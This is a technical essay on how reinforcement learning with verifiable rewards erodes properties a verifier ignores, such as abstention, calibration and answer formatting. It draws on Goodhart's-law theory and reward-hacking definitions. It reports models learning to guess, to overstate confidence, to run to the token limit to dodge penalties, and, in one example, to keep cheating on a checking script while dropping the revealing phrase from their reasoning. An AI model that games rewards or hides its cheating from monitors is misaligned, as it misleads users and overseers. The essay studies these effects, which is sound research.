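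An employee may respond to a bonus deliberately. A policy update requires no such choice, because it simply makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a more general result about objectives that leave something out. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. A resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states are possible. $C$ is also continuous and rises with each attribute, so all the attributes use the same limited resources. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

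The human asks a robot to maximize a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then moves through possible states until the proxy gets as close as it can to its highest attainable value. Their Theorem 1 states that if this process converges to a state $s^*$, then

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final state leaves some omitted attribute above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly frees budget without changing the proxy. Because the cost is continuous, the robot can use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy slightly. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so the original state wasn't the best one.

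The theorem describes only the end of the process. To illustrate the path to it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that the two scored attributes start at 2 and the two omitted ones at 6, and that none can fall below zero. If the system treats the attributes within each pair equally and uses up the spare budget first, it passes through these states:

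| Stage | Each scored attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The initial gains in the proxy do not reduce the omitted attributes. Further gains do reduce them, which is at first a worthwhile trade and then a harmful one, and utility ends up lower than it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level for every choice of two attributes in the proxy.

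Under the condition in their Theorem 2, such losses have no limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute too far must make the state either infeasible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then drives utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

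### When the theorem does not imply harm

Optimizing a proxy can drive an unscored attribute to its minimum without lowering overall utility. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers two attributes, $x$ and $y$, that can't be negative. Utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimization always ends near $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. If both attributes start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because $y$ can lose only 2 before it reaches its lower bound, while $x$ gains about 2.25.

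Theorem 2 doesn't settle such cases because it only covers what would happen if the bound were low enough. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even when utility has a lower limit. In other cases, the proxy and utility reach their maximum together. For example, if the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$, then giving up all of $x$ maximizes utility too.

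He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every possible state in which it reaches the minimum be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it identifies what to check. For willingness to say "I don't know", the check is whether a model that never abstains is worse than the original, however accurate it becomes. The answer may well be yes for medical advice and is probably no for competition mathematics.

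These results all concern the long run, and a training run may stop long before an omitted property reaches its minimum. Training against a verifier can also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the proxy can always rise, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and once every solution passes, giving up more of a property can't raise it. The theorem also assumes that the robot can find any feasible improvement, but a policy that always boxes its answers never samples the shorter, unboxed version that would score higher under a length reward.

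The assumption of a common budget matters most. If dropping a property frees nothing that raises the pass rate, the proof fails at its first step. The property is then under no active pressure, though the other mechanisms can still make it drift. If the property helps the model pass, training makes it more common. Predicting that a property will disappear therefore requires showing what the model gains by giving it up. This is difficult to show for readable reasoning, and the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 could have several causes.

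### Why "I don't know" loses

The verifier gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong guess, so it doesn't score abstention as such. But an output has room for only one final answer, so abstaining gives up the chance of being right. A guess with a 20% chance of being correct earns 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the model starts out abstaining on 30% of its attempts at such questions, the equation for competing formats predicts that this rate will fall to 1% in about 190 steps at $\eta = 0.1$.

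The pressure against abstaining weakens as questions get harder. Suppose seven of eight rollouts guess and one abstains. GRPO gets a learning signal from this group only if at least one guess is right, which happens 79% of the time if each guess has a 20% chance of being right, but only 7% of the time if each has a 1% chance. On an unanswerable question, every rollout gets 0, so there is no update. A binary reward therefore puts no direct pressure on abstention where it is most appropriate. If abstention declines there too, the change must have spread through shared parameters from questions the model can sometimes answer.

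Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) appear to have found this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but a refusal on these problems earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the models on mathematical word problems that people had confirmed were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% after training.

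In further runs, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned a reward. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard training first, then the result for training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusal of unanswerable problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
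| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

Three of the models learned to refuse, and the smallest needed 30% unanswerable problems to do so. Most of the accuracy losses were small. The larger losses on AMC 2023 are hard to interpret, because the test has only 40 problems and the model that barely learned to refuse lost as much accuracy as any other.

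Changing the reward for refusals on some problems thus reversed the trend, as one would expect if the original reward was suppressing refusals. It's less clear how well the models learned when to refuse. Another language model had written the unanswerable problems by editing real ones, and two of the researchers judged only 87% of a sample of these edits correct, so the training probably rewarded some refusals of problems that had an answer. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but all of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the model would still answer factual questions it could get right.

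### Stated confidence

A model can also express doubt as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one relevant paragraph from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. After training, they asked for a confidence with each answer and measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

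| Reward | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training that rewarded only correctness, the model's calibration error fell on the training task, probably because it got more answers right rather than because it became more cautious. The error rose on other tasks. Both results fit a model that always claims to be certain, since its calibration error would equal the share of answers it gets wrong. This model got 37% wrong on the training task and 46% wrong elsewhere, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

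Active pressure explains this overconfidence less well than it explains the loss of abstention. A binary reward doesn't target calibration, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, so a model that says "60%" instead of "100%" loses no reward. In these runs, the model trained only on correctness didn't state a confidence until the evaluation. Learning to commit to an answer may have made it sound more certain in general, which would be hitchhiking through shared parameters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect: GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers.

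The third row of the table comes from a reward that scores the stated confidence $q$ as well as the answer:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.6 on average if the model claims certainty, and 0.04 if it says 20%. In general, the best average reward for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is $p^2$, so the model still gains by finding better answers. Calibration improved greatly, with little or no loss of accuracy. But an error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

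### Losses that the reward may not have caused

Some declines in abstention after reasoning training have causes other than reinforcement learning. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) describes lost abstention and overconfidence as part of an "RLVR tax" and compares models on factual questions. The table shows how many questions each model left unanswered, along with its accuracy and calibration error on the questions that every model in its family attempted.

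| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (supervised fine-tuning) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B (reinforcement learning) | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 14 billion parameters, abstention had already collapsed in the model trained on worked examples, and the model trained with reinforcement learning left almost exactly as many questions unanswered. Binary rewards may still have contributed indirectly, because the examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and may have passed on a tendency not to abstain that it had acquired through reinforcement learning. In the DeepSeek comparison, abstention fell but calibration improved, so the two don't always get worse together.

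Part of the measured decline may also depend on how researchers count unattempted questions. Tu and colleagues treat a question as unattempted if they can't extract an answer from the output. A model that learns to present its answers in the expected format would seem to abstain less, even if it had been answering all along. They warn that other extraction rules would change the totals, so they emphasize the questions that all the models attempted.

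Guessing instead of abstaining can also inflate reported gains. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 30 right and abstains on the rest. After training, it does no better on those 60 but guesses on the other 40 and gets eight right. Its score rises from 30% to 38%, but its wrong answers more than double, from 30 to 62. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly criticizes influential public benchmarks for rewarding guessing by grading answers as simply right or wrong.

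Other gains shrink for reasons unrelated to abstention. When Tu and colleagues evaluated several published models under matched conditions, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition rather than the reported 46.7%. Like Wu and colleagues, they found signs of contamination in some Qwen models. Standard scores can therefore make a trade-off between accuracy and abstention look better than it is, because they overstate the gain in accuracy and leave out the loss of abstention.

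### Penalizing wrong answers

An obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns $r$. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $2p - 1$ on average, so abstaining pays when

$$p < \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

At $r = 0$, the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, and a guess with a 20% chance of being correct loses 0.6 on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats $r$ as an adjustable setting. Lowering it to −0.5, for example, would reduce the threshold to 25%.

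The penalty can also train a model to abstain too early. Suppose the model can't yet solve a problem, and six of its eight rollouts are wrong and two abstain. A binary reward gives all eight the same score, so GRPO makes no update. With the penalty and $r = 0$, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain on a problem it might have solved later in training. Once all eight rollouts abstain, their rewards are equal again, and GRPO makes no update that would restore the attempts.

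*KARL* (2026) reports such a collapse under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with excessive abstention early in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) notes that several earlier studies ran into "abstention traps" and vanishing gradients in practice, and derives both from theory. Some methods therefore vary the reward for abstaining by question. In TIAR, it ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search for information, bases the reward on the estimated chance of failure and lowers it if the model refuses too often.

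With a hard token limit, a model can also avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by reasoning until the limit cuts it off. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a rollout that submits no answer earns 0 whether the model says "I don't know" or runs out of tokens, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer saying "I don't know". In the paper's experiments, penalizing wrong answers led to longer rollouts, more truncation and fewer correct answers.

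## Where these mechanisms fit in taxonomies of Goodhart's law

If a model reasons until its token limit to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, it gets a better score without doing what its developers wanted. Such failures fall under Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, if a central bank tries to steer the economy by controlling one type of financial asset, banks can create another type, and the old relationship between the first type and the economy breaks down.

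Most people know a later version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

Goodhart's original wording describes the loss of boxed answers better than the popular version does. Before training, Qwen3-4B nearly always boxed its correct answers, and that regularity collapsed under training even though boxing was never a target. The popular version applies only if someone was using the pass rate as a measure of correct, boxed answers.

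*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. By this definition, drift in an unscored property can be a Goodhart effect only if the property is part of someone's goal. If nobody cares which quotation marks a model puts around its docstrings, a complete switch from one style to the other isn't a Goodhart effect of any type.

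### Four types of failure

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are usually not as good as their height suggests. If a proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then on average only half of any apparent advantage is real.

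In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the proxy without the usual change in the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric, but the pupils haven't learned anything more.

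Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### Matching hitchhiking and active pressure

Hitchhiking is regressional as long as training only changes how likely existing outputs are. For example, when an unusual phrase becomes more likely because it opened one successful solution, training is selecting for noise. Even when the correlation is real, the property changes because selecting outputs for one quality also selects for qualities correlated with it, just as a team selected for height also has larger feet.

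Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "ignored additional cause" for something that the goal depends on but the metric misses. An unscored property that someone values fits this description. They classify the resulting failures as regressional or extremal, and reserve the causal type for interventions, which don't include selecting among existing states.

But a policy update does more than select, because it changes the parameters that produce all the model's outputs. In the earlier checking-script puzzle, the phrase "ground truth" in the chain of thought was a useful sign of cheating. A penalty on the final output nearly eliminated the phrase but left the cheating in place, which is very close to altering the grades. The causal type therefore fits better when hitchhiking changes a feature that used to accompany the behaviour someone cares about.

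Active pressure resembles extremal Goodhart when the property starts to reduce reward only under stronger optimization. For instance, the plain-language summary reduced reward by almost nothing until solutions grew long enough to reach the token cap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also connects the extremal type with proxies that ignore relevant features, and cites the omitted-attributes theorem as a similar case.

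The loss of "I don't know" answers fits the extremal type less well. From the first training step, guessing gets more reward than abstaining on any question the model can sometimes answer, so the reward never agreed with a goal that values honest abstention. A guess raises the pass rate without the model knowing any more, which again resembles changing the grades. Active pressure is therefore extremal or causal depending on when the property starts to reduce reward.

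None of the mechanisms is adversarial in itself, since neither sampling noise nor an update rule has goals, but a trained model may come to act on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the cobra breeders' new goal as their old goal plus the regulator's metric. This also fairly describes a model that tries to work out what its grader rewards. Hitchhiking or direct reward could produce that tendency, and the adversarial type describes how the model then acts on it.

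Algorithmic bias does not fit naturally into any of the four types either, because an update rule can push a property in one direction even when the reward is assigned at random. One could call the clipped, length-normalized training objective a proxy for expected reward, but the bias would then be an error in that proxy rather than in the verifier.

In the table, optimization strength means how strongly the process favours outputs with higher reward, and training time means the number of updates.

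| Mechanism | Closest type | Dependence on optimization strength | Dependence on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | None; regressional is the nearest | Needs none | Spread grows with the square root of the number of steps until the property nears a limit |
| Algorithmic bias | None | Clipping bias can act under random rewards; length bias needs real differences in reward | Small pushes add up over steps |
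| Hitchhiking | Regressional, or causal when training changes a sign of quality but not the quality | Increases with it while the correlation lasts | Stops when the correlation breaks or the reward saturates |
| Active pressure | Extremal if the cost appears late, causal if it is there from the start | Increases with it, and may begin only past a threshold | Continues as long as giving up more of the property raises reward |

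Optimization pressure and training time usually increase together during a run, so a plot of a property against training steps can't separate their effects. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score, applies pressure without updating the model. It can reveal correlations and trade-offs, but not drift that accumulates over steps. Training on coin-flip rewards updates the model without applying pressure towards any property, so it can reveal that drift but not the correlations or trade-offs.

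### The case for counting random drift

The best argument for calling random drift a Goodhart effect is that each batch is a proxy for everything the policy might write, so chance differences between boxed and unboxed answers in the batch are errors in the proxy. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Random drift would then be a long series of small regressional effects. The result also meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the relationship between passing the verifier and the full goal can collapse during optimization.

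Unlike random drift, however, regressional Goodhart has a predictable direction, because the selected option is worse, on average, than one would expect from its proxy score. In the earlier example with two equally correct styles, the expected share of numbered steps stayed at 70% even though every run eventually lost one of the styles. That is a loss for a developer who wants each model to keep both styles, but a developer who only likes numbered steps has no expected loss.

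Random drift doesn't need selection pressure either. If the verifier in that example had passed every solution, the styles would have drifted in the same way, because each new model would still have learned from a finite sample. Random drift is therefore a Goodhart effect only if the proxy is the batch rather than the verifier. It's more useful to keep it separate, because optimizing less strongly, as Goodhart's law suggests, would not stop it.

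### Reward functions that leave terms out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make a policy worse by the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable.

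In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room.

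Yet this unhackable proxy allows the kind of drift seen with boxes. A robot that cleans all three rooms earns a proxy reward of 2, and it still earns 2 if it stops cleaning the kitchen, although the owner's total falls from 3 to 2. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition lets one reward change while the other stays the same, so it can represent an unscored property, but it doesn't classify this loss as hacking.

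The protection also disappears if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half of the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 by both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so a useful verifier that leaves out anything its developers value is likely to be hackable in this sense. The theorem is proved only for finite environments.

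That makes the definition a poor guide to which verifiers will cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest considering how likely training is to encounter a given sequence of policies. A theory of drift could provide that kind of information.

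*Correlated Proxies* proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. It is then hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

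This definition is hard to apply to an unscored property because $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ need not be unique. Two policies could both solve every problem and get the highest possible reward from the default verifier, even if one boxes every answer and the other boxes none. If the goal requires boxes, only the first has any value, so the result of applying the definition depends on which policy training reaches. Random drift and algorithmic bias can affect which one it reaches, but neither appears in the formula.

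### The geometry of proxy optimization

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. In these coordinates, the possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a policy's expected reward is a linear function of its position. Every reward function therefore corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy at first improves the true reward too. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, and the true reward may then start to fall.

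A two-dimensional example shows how this works for an unscored property. Let $x \ge 0$ be what the verifier scores and $y \ge 0$ a property it ignores. The proxy is $x$ and the true reward is $x+y$, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. If the policy starts at $x=1$, $y=2$, the outcome depends on which limit it reaches.

| Limit | True reward at the start | On reaching the limit | At the end |
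|---|---|---|---|
| $2x+y\le 10$ | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| $x+2y\le 10$ | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| $x\le 4$ | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Under the first limit, each further unit of $x$ reduces $y$ by two units, so the true reward falls. Under the second, it reduces $y$ by only half a unit, so the true reward keeps rising even as $y$ disappears. The angle between the rewards is the same in both cases, so the angle alone isn't enough to predict whether leaving a property out will do harm.

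Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often it does by sampling pairs of reward functions in small simulated environments and optimizing a range of proxies between them with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They also derived a rule that, given an upper bound on the angle, stops optimization once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved becomes too small. This prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

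The third limit in the table is the one that matters for random drift. It resembles a pass rate that can't go above 100%. The policy stops at $x=4$, $y=2$, but every other point with $x=4$ has the same proxy reward, so noise in training could move the policy along that edge and change $y$. The policies that Karwowski and colleagues study can't drift this way because they are calculated without sampled rollouts. One of their two methods chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the best total reward obtainable after that action and a smaller $\alpha$ means more pressure. Two actions with the same $Q$ are equally likely at every level of pressure, so if boxing an answer doesn't affect reward, this method stays equally likely to box it or leave it unboxed.

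### When the discrepancy is the missing property

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure $M$ as the goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$, and model optimization as keeping only the options with the highest $M$. In their main results, they assume that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent. The effect of optimization then depends on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how common very large discrepancies are.

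Suppose the goal $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error $\xi$ follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the average goal until it levels off. Beyond that point, $M$ and $G$ are uncorrelated among the selected options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless but harmless. If $\xi$ follows a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, the correlation turns negative and the average goal falls back to its value without selection. They call this strong Goodhart.

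*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same question, explains the effect of the tails. A very high $M$ could come from a high goal value, a large error or some of each. If both follow bell curves, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high $M$ most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. If errors have a much heavier tail than the goal, a very high $M$ almost certainly comes from a large error, and selecting for it doesn't improve the goal. As long as the two are independent, though, selection can't make the goal worse on average than a random choice would.

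An unscored property breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the verifier measures quality $Q$, while the goal also includes a property $X$ that it ignores. Then

$$M = Q,\qquad G = Q + X,\qquad \xi = M - G = -X.$$

The discrepancy is the omitted property with its sign reversed, so it is usually correlated with the goal, which contains that property. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems that classify different tails assume the discrepancy and the goal are independent, so they don't apply to an omitted property. They include one result without this assumption, in which selecting for $M$ makes the average goal infinitely bad, but it is a constructed worst case.

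Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. Their results for goals and discrepancies that follow bell curves cover this case, at least for a verifier that gives graded scores. With $a$ for the variance of $G$, $b$ for the variance of $\xi$ and $c$ for their covariance, the average goal under strict selection is approximately

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If $Q$ and $X$ both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, then $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=-1$, and the fraction equals 1. The goal rises one for one with the measure because the missing property stays at its average. If $Q$ and $X$ have a covariance of −0.4, then $a=1.2$, $b=1$ and $c=-0.6$, and the fraction is 0.6. Each unit of measured quality then comes with a drop of 0.4 units in the property. The Lande equation gives the same answer, so the formula describes hitchhiking. In this case, the property becomes rarer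 because it correlates negatively with success.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call both cases benign. The correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the selected options, but the goal keeps rising. A developer who cares about $X$ might disagree, because the goal as a whole can rise while $X$, one part of it, steadily falls.

They also define "strong" and "weak" differently from the 2024 paper. An outcome is strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal stays below its maximum. The power-law example, in which the goal falls back to its average, therefore changes from strong to weak. They do find a strong case when a goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy depend on each other. In that case the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, whereas heavier tails make the outcome worse when the two are independent.

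These models explain less when the verifier only passes or fails outputs, because it gives selection little to work with. If 30% of outputs pass, keeping the best 30% removes every failure, and the measure can't distinguish between the outputs that remain. Such selection makes each passing output at most 3.3 times as likely as before. A harmful passing output that appeared once in a million samples would then appear about once in 300,000. Heavy tails can still matter if some passing outputs are bad enough, but selection by the verdict alone can't explain how a rare habit such as leaving out the box becomes nearly universal. That requires repeated updates, which none of the selection-based models include.

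### Why causal Goodhart looked regressional

Gao and colleagues did measure what happens during training, though with learned reward models instead of verifiers. In 2022 they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, the "gold" standard, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. They described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started:

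$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as regressional Goodhart. Under the paper's assumptions, selecting for noise reduces how much the gold score rises as the proxy score rises, but never makes the gold score fall. The paper attributes the eventual decline in gold score, described by $\beta$, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

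Causal Goodhart has no term of its own. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces longer answers that aren't more informative, and the proxy score rises more than the gold score, just as it would if the proxy contained random errors. Gao and colleagues say they would expect the two types to behave similarly in their experiments, but they didn't measure this separately, and the two score curves couldn't distinguish the types. That would require lengthening answers without adding information and seeing which score changed.

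The same limitation applies to unscored properties. If the gold model rewards a property that the proxy misses, losing that property affects the gold score, but the effect is mixed with those of every other difference between the two models. If neither model rewards the property, neither curve reflects its loss.

Such a change would appear only in the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increase its KL divergence but neither score. Random drift is one such change. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the policy's distance from its starting point, a pure random walk should increase it in proportion to the number of steps, and a steady push in proportion to the square of that number. In runs without a KL penalty, they found roughly quadratic growth, which suggests that most of the movement had a consistent direction.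 We can't tell from this growth how much of the movement the reward caused.

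## What can hold an unscored property in place

In the runs that Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective opposed movement that left the reward unchanged. A KL penalty does oppose it. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

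The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the verifier, so moving away from the reference policy lowers the objective even if every verdict stays the same.

### Equal rewards keep their original odds

To find the best policy, take the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability $\pi(y)$, add a constant $c$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero:

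$$R(y) - \beta\Bigl(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Bigr) + c = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same short derivation. For any two outputs, the formula implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

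Let $y_1$ be a correct solution with a boxed answer and $y_2$ the same solution without the box. The default verifier passes both, so the exponential equals 1 and the two keep the odds they had under the reference policy, however small $\beta$ is. The penalty therefore cancels random drift at the optimum. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result for graded rewards, where responses with the same reward keep their reference odds.

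A KL penalty only limits active pressure. If a length reward gives the unboxed version 0.02 more reward, the odds of that version rise by a factor of 1.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.01$ and by almost 500 million at $\beta = 0.001$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty may not prevent the damage at all if a graded reward has heavy-tailed errors.

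The penalty also limits hitchhiking. Suppose the reference policy passes 40% of the time on some prompt, and a property appears in 70% of its passes and 50% of its failures. The property starts out in $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 58\%$ of outputs. The optimal policy keeps both rates, so the property's overall frequency can change only through the share of outputs that pass.

| $\beta$ | Pass rate | Share with the property |
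|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 58% |
| 1 | 64% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 70% |

As $\beta$ shrinks further, the share of outputs with the property levels off at 70%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to its passing outputs. Of all the policies that always pass, it is the closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. Without the KL penalty, all of those policies are equally good, whether the property appears in 70% of their outputs or in none.

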